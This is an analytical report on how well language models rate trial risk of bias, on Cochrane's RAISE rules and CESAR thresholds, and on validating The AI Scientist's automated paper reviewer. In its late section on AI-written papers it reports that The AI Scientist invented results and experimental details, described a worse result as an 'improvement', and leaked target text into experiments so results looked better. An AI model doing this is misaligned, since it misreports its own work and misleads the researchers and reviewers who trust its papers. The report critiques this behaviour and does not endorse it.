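Human raters using RoB 1 usually quote the text that supports each rating. For 1,048 such ratings, Huang, Tang and colleagues gave the models a short extract from the trial report, split into numbered sentences. The models had to pick the sentences that were relevant to the question and then rate the risk of bias.

The researchers measured how well the model's chosen sentences matched the human raters' quotes by dividing the number of sentences both picked by the number either picked. If the human quoted one sentence and the model picked that sentence and one more, the overlap is 1/2, or 0.5. They counted an overlap of at least 0.8 as strong.

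The "blind guess rate", the share of all ratings that were correct despite a weak overlap, ranged from 32 to 48 percent. The "reasoning failure rate", the share of ratings with a strong overlap that were wrong, ranged from 19 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40 percent for Baichuan M2.

"Blind guess" is a misleading name for most of these cases. When the human quoted three sentences or fewer, only an exact match reaches the 0.8 threshold, so a model that found the right sentence and added another counts as guessing. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces Gemini 3 Flash's blind-guess rate from 46 percent to 3 percent, so nearly all its supposed guesses shared some text with the human quotes.

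Even a complete mismatch may not mean that the model guessed. In one example, the question was whether missing outcome data had biased a trial of two treatments for a skin disease. The human quote was about how many patients the researchers had decided to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked two sentences about how the researchers had filled in missing data statistically and which patients they had analysed. These sentences had zero overlap with the human quote but seem more relevant to the question.

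The human quotes also don't seem to contain everything needed for a rating. One model was 61.4 percent accurate when given only those quotes, compared with 64.2 percent with the whole extract. The difference is small and comes from a single run, but it is a reason not to treat the quotes as the only valid evidence.

Correct ratings without support are still a concern. The published percentages fit a sample in which humans rated 751 of the 1,048 items as low risk, so a rater who always answered "low" would have been right 72 percent of the time. But a low blind guess rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because the rate also falls when a model gets more ratings wrong. Baichuan M2 had the lowest blind guess rate and the highest reasoning failure rate.

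The reasoning failures are also hard to interpret. In one case, the human raters and Gemini 3.1 Pro quoted the same sentence from a trial report, which acknowledged that the study was open-label, meaning that nobody was blinded. Gemini rated the risk of bias from lack of blinding as high, while the humans rated it as low. The trial counted certain cells in patients' blood, and the humans may have thought that knowing the treatment would hardly change the count. That reason is not in the quoted sentence, so finding the right passage was not enough to reach the humans' rating.

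### Letting code apply the rules

If a model answers questions better than it applies the rules, a program can apply the rules instead. Chintalapati and colleagues' ROBOTO2 software works this way. It finds the three paragraphs of a trial report that best match each signalling question and asks a model to answer from them and explain its answer. A person can correct the answer, the explanation or the choice of paragraphs. Code based on Cochrane's flowcharts then calculates the domain and overall ratings. *AutoForest* (2026), a system that extracts trial results and plots them for a meta-analysis, divides the work between model and code in the same way.

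Chintalapati and colleagues tested four models on 245 pediatric trials that experts had assessed by hand. In a separate set of 276 trials, experts used the software with GPT-3.5's suggestions. The table gives F1 scores for the models' answers to the signalling questions in the first set, with "yes" and "probably yes" merged. For the second set, it gives the share of suggested answers that experts kept.

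| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole report | GPT-3.5, three paragraphs | GPT-3.5's answers that experts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.81 | 0.82 | 49% |
| Deviations | 0.84 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Missing outcome data | 0.80 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.88 | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selective reporting | 0.77 | 0.59 | 48% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model overall. Its published average across all questions is 0.71, which is lower than its score in every domain, so the researchers must have calculated it differently. The model did worst at judging selective reporting, which often requires documents other than the trial report.

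The experts replaced 42 percent of GPT-3.5's answers, including about half of those on randomization, even though GPT-3.5 had scored well on that domain in the first set. Some of these changes may have been from "yes" to "probably yes", which doesn't affect the rating. Two experts using the software also agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.40), so some of the replaced answers may have been right.

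Code guarantees that the ratings follow from the answers, but it also applies the same rules to wrong answers. For example, a single answer of "no information" on whether the allocation was concealed rules out an overall rating of low risk. Without human corrections, ROBOTO2 rated 101 of the 276 trials as high risk, while the experts rated 47 as high risk.

Chintalapati and colleagues link this strictness to the stronger models' tendency to answer "no information" too often. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-3.5, the model used for these trials, which almost never gave that answer in their tests. If the 101 ratings came from GPT-3.5's answers, it must usually have given a definite answer that was wrong or stricter than the experts'.

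Using code to apply the rules helps more when the model applies them badly itself. In LogiMed-RoB, code raised agreement with human domain ratings by three percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by five for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 61.2 to 66.2 percent), and by 20 for Llama 4 Maverick (from 46.4 to 66.6 percent). Llama's agreement was then nearly the same as Claude's, although only 1.3 percent of Llama's assessments were consistent from end to end, compared with 29.9 percent of Claude's.

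Huang, Lai and colleagues, who compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two groups of human raters on 40 trials, found a similar pattern. Deriving the rating from the model's answers helped most on deviations, in the 20 trials they assessed for the effect of keeping to the treatment. Agreement there rose from 55 to 95 percent with the fresh consensus, and from 50 to 77.5 percent with Cochrane's ratings. The 95 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the fresh consensus was "high risk" for 19 of the 20 trials. On measurement of the outcome, agreement rose from 76 to 85 percent with the fresh consensus but did not change with Cochrane's ratings. On randomization and missing data, agreement with either standard hardly changed.

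Using code also makes disagreements easier to settle. If a person and a model rate a trial differently, and the person didn't override the rule, they must have answered at least one question differently. The person can then reread the report with that question in mind. But a mistake in the code affects every trial with the same answers. The example from LogiMed-RoB that contradicts Cochrane's table is a good reason to test such a program on every row of the official tables before using it in a review.

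## Cochrane's study of AI tools and its performance thresholds

Reviewers who want to use an AI model have to decide how well it must perform, preferably before they see its results. Cochrane and its partners now require review teams to justify that decision. Cochrane is also running a study, CESAR, that sets numerical thresholds for dropping weak AI tools. The thresholds cover finding studies and extracting data, but not rating risk of bias.

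### The rules for using AI in a review

The rules are based on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers. The first gives recommendations for everyone involved in reviews, the second covers building and testing AI tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, explain that people from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an international group on review automation started the work, and that more than 30 authors later joined. The first version appeared in September 2024, and the expanded three-paper version followed in 2025.

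In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that publish reviews endorsed the aims of RAISE in a joint statement, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including risk-of-bias ratings. The statement doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be.

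The third RAISE paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane has reproduced on its website. They range from uses that are acceptable if the team accounts for the tool's limitations to uses that nobody should rely on. Two categories in between matter most here. "Human verification required" typically means that a person reads everything the tool produced and corrects it where necessary. "Requires validation within the review" means that the team may use the output if it tests the tool on that review and finds the performance adequate, for example comparable to that of humans.

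In June 2026, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, Ella Flemyng, summarised the advice for tools built on language models as "proceed with mitigations". Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that the review team must either verify the output or validate the tool within the review. Thomas and Hair count quality assessment, which includes rating risk of bias, among the uses that require validation.

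Neither safeguard is very strong for risk-of-bias ratings. The two clinicians who checked the ratings of the fine-tuned model TRoB-1 corrected only 31 of its 85 errors, so a human check can leave most of a model's errors uncorrected.

Validating a model within one review is also difficult because most reviews are small. Suppose a team rates 20 trials by hand and the model matches 18 of the ratings. The 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70 to 97 percent, so the model could be poor or excellent. The cannabis review that Minozzi and colleagues used had only 16 trials, so a test of this size would have required rating every trial by hand, and the model would have saved no work. Evidence from several reviews would help, provided the reviewers used the same appraisal tool and interpreted its questions the same way.

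### How CESAR compares AI tools with humans

CESAR, short for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods, pools evidence in this way for other parts of a review. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe the protocol in a paper of the same name. The study covers three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, reading full texts to decide which studies to include, and extracting data. In Cochrane reviews, two trained researchers usually do each task independently. CESAR compares that process with people using an AI tool and with the tool working alone.

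The comparison takes place during 10 to 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews. The researchers borrowed the design from drug trials that test several treatments against a shared control group and can drop weak treatments or add new ones without starting again. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner argues that this design suits AI because the results of an ordinary evaluation may be out of date before anyone uses them.

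The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Cochrane received 48 submissions, scored them and had its AI methods group rank a shortlist of nine. The shortlist included otto-SR, the system described earlier that had very high risk-of-bias agreement. It scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, against 6 for Laser AI, but that was only one of the criteria. Five other tools are in reserve. Cochrane says that choosing a tool for the study is not an endorsement.

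Gerald Gartlehner, who leads the study, has disclosed an institutional conflict of interest because RTI International, a research institute he is affiliated with, made an equity investment in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that he has no personal relationship with either developer. Publishing in advance the rules for dropping a tool leaves less room for favouritism, though people still have to judge how serious each error is.

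Besides accuracy, the researchers measure how long each task takes, including any checking, and how easy the tools are to use. They also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to measure random variation in the results. But a company may change the model behind its product, and these runs can't show the effect of that.

Cochrane planned interim analyses for the middle of 2026 and results for later in the year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner works, lists the project as ending on 30 November 2026. The team doesn't appear to have published results as of early December.

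### The thresholds

The table gives the thresholds that Flemyng published in June 2026. The brackets show the slightly different thresholds for data extraction that Gartlehner presented in April. A tool is ruled out if it crosses either boundary.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening, specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
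| Data extraction, sensitivity | below 92% (90%) | below 97% (98%) |
| Data extraction, major errors | above 3% | above 2% (2.5%) |

In screening, the positive cases are the relevant studies, so specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that the tool excludes. The required specificity is much lower, which makes sense because wrongly including a study wastes somebody's time reading it, while wrongly excluding one means the review may never use it.

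The sensitivity thresholds come from a survey of what people expect from AI. According to Gartlehner's April slides, the lower threshold is the 25th percentile of the answers and the upper is the 75th, so about a quarter of respondents would have accepted a screening sensitivity of 80 percent or less, and about a quarter wanted 95 percent or more. The limits on major errors come from an earlier study of data extraction with a language model.

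Flemyng and Gartlehner both acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on what counts as good enough. Setting thresholds in advance is still useful, because it stops researchers from choosing a threshold that their preferred tool passes after they have seen the results. But a threshold set in advance may be wrong. A survey of expectations is a weak basis for choosing one, since respondents may not know how many errors humans make or how many a review can tolerate.

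### Why surviving the stopping rule is weak evidence

Suppose a review has 50 relevant studies and a tool finds 45. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, well above the first boundary for screening, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 79 to 96 percent. Because the upper end is above 95 percent, the tool also clears the second boundary and stays in Cochrane's study, even though the data are compatible with it missing one relevant study in five.

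The rule gets stricter as a tool is tested on more relevant studies. If the same tool found 90 of 100 relevant studies, its sensitivity would still be 90 percent, but the interval would run from about 83 to 94 percent and the tool would be excluded.

With 50 relevant studies, a tool needs to find at least 45 to pass. If it finds each study independently with the same probability, its chance of passing is as follows.

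| True sensitivity | Chance of surviving with 50 relevant studies |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 85% | 22% |

The rule is reasonable for an interim analysis, which aims to drop clearly weak tools without dropping good ones by chance. It rarely drops a tool that meets the 95 percent target, but it often keeps one that misses twice as many studies as the target allows, and sometimes one that misses three times as many.

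The second boundary is called the "non-inferiority margin", which is confusing because CESAR's stopping rule uses the favourable end of the confidence interval. In a drug trial, researchers normally call a new treatment non-inferior only if even the unfavourable end is better than the margin. Under that test, a tool could show a sensitivity of at least 95 percent only if the lower end of its interval reached 95 percent. Even a tool that missed nothing would have to be tested on about 73 relevant studies to reach that level.

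The rule also compares the tool with a fixed number, so passing it doesn't directly show whether the tool is as good as people. CESAR has a human comparison group, but Gartlehner describes the planned statistical analysis as exploratory and descriptive. That is sensible with 10 to 15 reviews, but it means the study may not establish that any tool performs as well as humans.

The threshold for major errors seems to contain a mistake. The upper end of the interval is the most favourable value that the data allow for sensitivity, but the least favourable for errors. Taken literally, the rule would drop a tool that made no major errors in 100 extracted items, because the upper end of its interval would be 3.7 percent. The tool would need about 190 items without a major error to be kept. This contradicts Flemyng's explanation that a tool should be dropped only if its most optimistic estimate falls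 short, so the researchers probably mean the lower end.

### One human, two humans and a machine

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues cite an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone has a 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, which is a sensitivity of 87 percent. If CESAR treated this person as one of its tools, and the person found 87 of 100 relevant studies, the upper end of the interval would be about 92 percent and the rule would drop the person from the study.

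Cochrane's usual process does better than a single screener because it uses two people. If each misses 13 percent of relevant studies, their mistakes are independent, and one vote is enough to keep a study, together they will miss only about 2 percent. In practice, they will miss more, because some abstracts mislead everyone. The 95 percent target is therefore probably between what one person and two people achieve. That is a demanding standard for a tool that replaces one of two screeners, but a tool that replaces both should arguably exceed it.

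As with the second raters in the 2024 benchmark, a tool can be useful even if it is worse than a person. A single screener who misses 13 percent of relevant studies might work with a tool that finds only 80 percent, the lowest estimate that CESAR allows. If their mistakes are independent, they will miss the same 2.6 percent of studies (0.13 × 0.20) and together find about 97 percent. Comparing people working with and without the tool accounts for any overlap in their mistakes, so it is more informative than the tool's sensitivity alone.

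Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that humans also make errors in about 15 percent of the data items they extract for systematic reviews. Most of these errors are minor, such as rounding mistakes, so it would be unfair to count every affected item as missed. Doing so would give human extraction a sensitivity of about 85 percent, which would fail CESAR's first boundary.

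### Errors that change a review's conclusions

CESAR grades errors by their possible effects. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. A moderate error may affect how someone interprets the data but does not lead to a wrong conclusion. The lowest grade covers differences that would most likely not matter.

Suppose two tools each extract 100 numbers. The first makes five rounding errors. The second makes four errors, but each one swaps the results of the treatment and control groups, so a helpful drug looks harmful. The second tool is more accurate, at 96 percent against 95, but any reviewer would prefer the first. A threshold for accuracy alone would favour the second tool, whereas a limit of 3 percent on major errors rules it out.

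The researchers also plan to measure how errors affect the results of meta-analyses and the ratings of how certain the evidence is. Gartlehner says that nobody has yet measured how often AI changes a review's conclusions, although many people assume that AI is acceptable as long as it doesn't change them. The rate of changed conclusions is the most relevant outcome in the study and the one it can measure least precisely. Even if AI errors changed no conclusions in 15 reviews, the confidence interval for that rate would extend to about 20 percent.

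Researchers could grade risk-of-bias errors in the same way. If a review limits its main analysis to low-risk trials, confusing "low risk" with "some concerns" adds or removes a trial, while confusing "some concerns" with "high risk" doesn't affect that analysis. Adding or removing a trial has the largest effect when the trial is big enough to dominate the pooled result. A researcher could repeat the meta-analysis using the model's ratings and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, someone would still need to decide which ratings were better, because the model might have corrected a human mistake.

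### The missing pass mark for risk of bias

For now, CESAR sets no performance threshold for rating risk of bias. The Stockholm Environment Institute, one of the partners, has a summary of the protocol on its website that mentions risk-of-bias assessment, but the abstract by Gartlehner and colleagues lists only data extraction and the two kinds of screening. The researchers could add other stages later.

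A good result in CESAR would therefore be no reason to trust the same product's risk-of-bias ratings. Nested Knowledge already offers a feature that uses a language model to fill in appraisal tools. The company's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* tells customers either to check all of the feature's output or to validate it within their review. The company interprets RAISE to mean that language models should only supplement human appraisal, and that low agreement between human raters makes good reference ratings hard to assemble. It has a commercial interest in how people read the guidance, but this interpretation does little to help it sell the feature.

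*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports the survey behind CESAR's thresholds, which 92 people answered in June and July 2025. They expected 90 percent for risk-of-bias ratings made with AI, compared with 95 percent for data extraction. The survey was open to anyone with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI, so the respondents may not be typical of reviewers. Flemyng also notes that some of them were confused about what the questions meant.

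Human reviewers often agree with each other on well under 90 percent of ratings. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, two groups of people gave the same overall RoB 2 rating only 54 percent of the time. Agreement can be higher with a different tool and a well-coordinated team. The two reviewers in the TRoB-1 study agreed on 93 percent of their RoB 1 ratings before discussion. A 90 percent threshold could therefore be easy to reach in one review and impossible in another.

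It is reasonable to hold AI to a higher standard than people. If thousands of teams use the same model, its mistakes may recur in all their reviews, whereas different human teams will make at least some different mistakes. But nobody can show that a model meets a 90 percent standard by comparing it with ratings that another expert team would reproduce only half the time.

RAISE's example of adequate performance, "comparable to human performance", avoids that problem, but the team still has to decide which humans to compare the model with and how close its performance must be to theirs. A model that agreed with experts as often as a second group of experts did could meet this standard and still fall far below the 90 percent that the survey respondents expected. A later section describes a statistical test whose pass mark is based on how much the human raters disagree. A team that follows Flemyng's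 advice would choose between these standards before running the model, and also decide which errors matter most for its review.

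## An automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions on machine-learning papers

Machine-learning researchers publish their most prestigious papers at conferences. Usually, three or four reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. A committee then accepts or rejects the paper, without a fixed list of questions like those in RoB 2. Researchers who test AI models as reviewers often use the committee's decision as the reference standard.

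The best-known automated reviewer is part of The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning research ideas, runs the experiments and writes a paper on the results. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported that this reviewer predicts acceptance about as well as humans do. They then used it to grade papers that AI had written.

### Five reviews and a final decision

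The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It gets the text of a paper and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It reviews each paper five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only by chance. The same model then acts as area chair, reads all five reviews and makes the final decision. It does not search the literature, so it has to judge a paper's novelty from what it learned in training.

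Lu and colleagues needed a cheap way to grade many AI-written papers. They ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers. Papers also scored higher when the system had more computing power for its experiments. They concluded from the first trend that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

The validation supports much weaker claims about the reviewer than two organizations have made. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, says the results suggest that the reviewer is as reliable as humans at scoring "newly written AI papers". The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls it a "credible, scalable proxy for human expert judgment".

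### Validation against ICLR decisions

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on two samples of papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. One sample had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have seen in training. The other was from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, and was about as large, judging by the published figures. For the statistical tests, they used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, 698 in total from the earlier years and 876 from 2025.

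The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. In the table, the first committee's decisions are the standard for scoring the second's. The kappas, the share of papers each rater accepted, and the scores for accepting every paper are calculated from the published rates.

| | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
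|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted in the reference standard | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Papers the rater accepted | 26% | 58% | 66% |
| Accepted papers also accepted by the rater | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| Rejected papers also rejected by the rater | 83% | 55% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
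| F1 score for accepting everything | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The Automated Reviewer does about as well as the second committee by balanced accuracy and kappa. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in accuracy on balanced samples, but that doesn't show they are equal, because the 2025 data are compatible with the model being anywhere from about six points worse than the humans to five points better.

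Most of the Automated Reviewer's lead over humans in F1 score comes from the samples, although Sakana AI presents the scores as showing that the model beats humans. F1 rises with the share of accepted papers in the sample. A rater who accepted every ICLR paper without reading it would score 0.52 or 0.61, also higher than the human committee's 0.49. If the ICLR samples had contained as small a share of accepted papers as the NeurIPS one, the Automated Reviewer's error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.54 for the earlier years and 0.51 for 2025.

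The Automated Reviewer and the second NeurIPS committee had similar balanced accuracies but also made opposite errors. The committee rejected half of the papers that the first committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. A conference that let the Automated Reviewer decide alone would accept far too many papers.

The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on the prompt. In an extended version of the article with the same title, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) varied whether they told the model to favor acceptance or rejection when uncertain. The figures are for a single review instead of five.

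| Instruction | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 15% | 65% |
| Accept when uncertain | 88% | 0% | 42% |
| Reject when uncertain | 18% | 41% | 74% |

Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from either instruction and kept the original prompt. But for someone who wants to keep weak papers out, the third row is much better than the first. It also shows that the model's acceptance rate is weak evidence of the papers' quality unless someone has calibrated the prompt.

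The choice of model also matters. In the same tests, GPT-4o rejected 88 percent of the accepted papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74 percent of the rejected ones. The five-review version of o4-mini had the highest balanced accuracy, 77 percent, but the margin of error was 11 points, and its accuracy fell to 69 percent in the main validation. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the best of many versions using a small sample.

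Another problem is that Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions but based the trend across models on its average scores. They do report AUC, which normally measures how often a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. But when a rater gives only two answers, AUC is the same as balanced accuracy, and the published AUC values match the reviewer's accept-or-reject error rates almost everywhere. Lu and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated AUC from the decisions rather than the scores. If so, the validation doesn't show that a paper with a score of 4 is better than one with a score of 3.

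### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, about 10 percent of the total. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes a repeat of this experiment when the conference was much larger. The organisers chose 10 percent of the papers at random, made a copy of each, and gave the two copies to different reviewers and area chairs. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the authors did, and the organisers asked them to answer each set of reviews independently.

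| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, the committees agreed on 77 percent of the papers, mostly because they both rejected so many. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.34. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other, while most rejected papers were rejected by both, so acceptance is a noisier label than rejection. The committees agreed even less on which papers to pick for the conference's special talks. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

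Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed area chairs about papers on which the two committees disagreed, and 48 percent of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Another 45 percent supported the chair's own committee's decision, and 7 percent preferred the other committee's. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were finally rejected for what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

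The experiment may overstate the noise in normal reviewing. Some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This could have made the two decisions differ more often.

Lu and colleagues also left out the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without these papers, the human balanced accuracy is 65 or 66 percent, depending on which committee is the standard. Counting them as rejections by both committees would raise it to about 67 percent. These choices change the human figure by nearly as much as the gap between the model's 69 percent and the humans' 66.

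Lu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing ICLR papers with NeurIPS papers is inexact, but say they had no alternative because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions and the 2021 experiment is the only modern measurement of human consistency. That is a good reason to make the comparison, but the two sets of papers may still differ in difficulty. If NeurIPS had more borderline papers than ICLR, its committees would have disagreed more even if they were better judges than the model. A fair test would run the model on the same 882 NeurIPS papers.

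### Predicting a decision without judging the paper

Even on the same papers, a model could match the committee as often as a second committee does and still be a worse judge. Suppose 70 percent of possible committees would accept a paper. Two randomly chosen committees will agree about it 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A rater that always answers "accept" for papers of this kind, because it has learned that they usually get in, will match a committee 70 percent of the time. Its consistency raises agreement by 12 points, even though it has noticed nothing the committees missed.

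*The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes the first version of the project, made a similar comparison with scores from an earlier reviewer based on GPT-4o. On 500 ICLR papers, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while pairs of individual human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14. The preprint took this as a sign that the model agrees with the average reviewer more closely than individual reviewers agree with each other. But an average is less noisy than a single score, so correlations with it tend to be higher. If any two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.21 (0.14 × √3 / √1.28). On that basis, the model agreed with the average score slightly less than a human reviewer would.

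In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) estimated how well any rater could predict acceptance. They used the NeurIPS results to fit a model in which each paper has its own probability of acceptance. Their rough estimate is that even a rater who knew every probability would be right on only about 80 percent of a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The useful range of accuracy therefore runs from 50 percent, which is chance, to about 80 percent, and the second committee and the Automated Reviewer are both roughly in the middle.

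They also trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, only on papers and their accept-or-reject decisions. It was 68 percent accurate on recent ICLR papers, 2.7 percentage points better than the best of the much larger general models they tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did better with images of the pages than with the text, and lost little accuracy when the researchers fitted a whole paper into a single image. Since this model is unlikely to understand research better than GPT-5.5, predicting acceptance is probably a different skill from judging research, and a model can predict acceptance well by recognising what accepted papers look like.

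Human reviews may also be growing more similar to the models' reviews. Konan and colleagues cite estimates that AI had substantially edited up to 17 percent of reviews at some conferences. If reviewers use the same models that researchers are testing, agreement between reviewers and models will rise even if neither becomes more accurate.

### Training data and formatting cues

A model that saw a paper's decision in training could repeat it from memory. Lu and colleagues used the 2025 sample to test for this. Balanced accuracy fell from 69 percent on the earlier sample to 66 percent on the 2025 one, and they concluded that contamination had "at most, a minimal effect". The drop is within the margin of error, so the data are consistent with no memorisation or with a loss of up to about eight points. The two samples also contain different papers, which could hide or exaggerate an effect. But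 anyone worried about memorisation can rely on the 66 percent alone.

Konan and colleagues offer some support for Lu and colleagues' view. GPT-5.5 recognised many of their test papers, but the decisions it reported remembering were no more accurate than chance once they accounted for its tendency to answer "accept". It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on the others.

Formatting is a more serious problem, because testing on newer papers doesn't solve it. Yamada and colleagues disclose that the accepted ICLR papers were final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions. They expect this to cause only a slight bias. But authors revise final versions in response to reviews, which gave the accepted papers an advantage that played no part in the committee's decision. Final formatting and text that identifies the authors can also reveal the decision directly,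 as Konan and colleagues warn. They left ICLR 2024 out of their own data because its accepted papers were available only as final versions.

Nobody has shown that o4-mini used these cues. Konan and colleagues removed them from their own data, and the best general model still reached about 65 percent on ICLR papers. But that model was newer than o4-mini, so o4-mini might have done worse without the cues.

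### Acceptance and soundness

A committee may reject a sound paper because it is dull or accept an exciting one that contains a mistake. Acceptance therefore measures something different from risk of bias, which concerns only whether a study's result can be trusted.

With the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, a smaller event that accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. The human reviewers knew that some papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, though the team withdrew it as planned. It reported that a method for helping neural networks generalise did not work. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57 percent of the test data also appeared in the training data, which makes it hard to tell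 whether a network has generalised. The reviewers had recommended acceptance without mentioning this problem, which they had little chance of finding from the paper alone.

A model that predicted those reviewers perfectly would have accepted the paper too. Lu and colleagues don't claim that acceptance proves soundness, and the extended version advises against taking the system's papers at face value. It also says that the Automated Reviewer reads only the finished paper because human reviewers usually do, although experiment logs could improve its reviews. Restricting the model to the paper makes the comparison with humans fairer, but the model can then miss the same mistakes they do.

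*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests soundness more directly by planting errors in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, after the models' training cutoffs, and checking whether the models find them. Researchers can also ask scientists to rate each criticism in a review, as a later section describes.

### From human-written to AI-written papers

The validation used only conference submissions, which Lu and colleagues treat as human-written. Sakana AI's conclusion about AI-written papers holds only if the reviewer works equally well on them, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

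In papers by people, polished writing and careful experiments probably go together to some extent, since both take effort and skill. A reviewer that responds mostly to polish can therefore predict acceptance fairly well. But a language model can write a polished paper about a broken experiment. Yamada and colleagues found that The AI Scientist sometimes invented results or experimental details, and described a result that was 3.3 percent worse as an "improvement". In language-modelling experiments, it sometimes gave the model the text it was supposed to predict, which made the results look impressive. A reviewer that sees only the finished paper may give it a higher score because of such an error.

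The team's reading of one AI-written paper, about a method for generating data, supports this concern. The team found that a component meant to enlarge the input had no real effect, and that the method might work for reasons other than the ones the paper gives. Finding these problems took expert knowledge, and the Automated Reviewer only partly identified them.

Lu and colleagues have some evidence that the reviewer works on AI-written papers. With its usual prompt, it rated all three workshop submissions below the standard of a main conference, and the team agreed. After they adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated only one paper above the workshop's standard, the one the human reviewers had favoured. But picking one of the three papers at random would give the same result a third of the time. The team also inspected papers by four models and judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's the best and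 GPT-4o's second best, which matched the reviewer's scores. That is more useful evidence, though the team doesn't say in the extended version that the inspection was blind.

The automated reviewer may be more lenient toward better-written papers, and the writing improves from one model to the next. Scores would then rise even if the experiments stayed equally flawed. If the reviewer were equally lenient toward every model's papers, this would not undermine the claim that newer models write better ones. The trend is statistically strong, with release date explaining about half of the variation in scores, but a significance test can't distinguish better research from better prose.

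There is also less evidence than there appears to be. Each point in the trend is the average of three or six papers, all based on three ideas. In the test of computing power, the sample size of 30 for each point is six papers reviewed five times each. Repeating a review reduces the noise from the reviewer but doesn't show how the system would do on other ideas.

Newer models very plausibly produced better papers, especially at the low end, where the oldest or weakest models often failed at basic tasks. Konan and colleagues found that general models were good at spotting the lowest-rated human papers but close to chance on middling ones. If the same holds for AI-written papers, the Automated Reviewer can probably distinguish a hopeless paper from a competent one, but its scores would become less informative as papers approach the standard for acceptance, where Lu and colleagues most want to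 measure progress.

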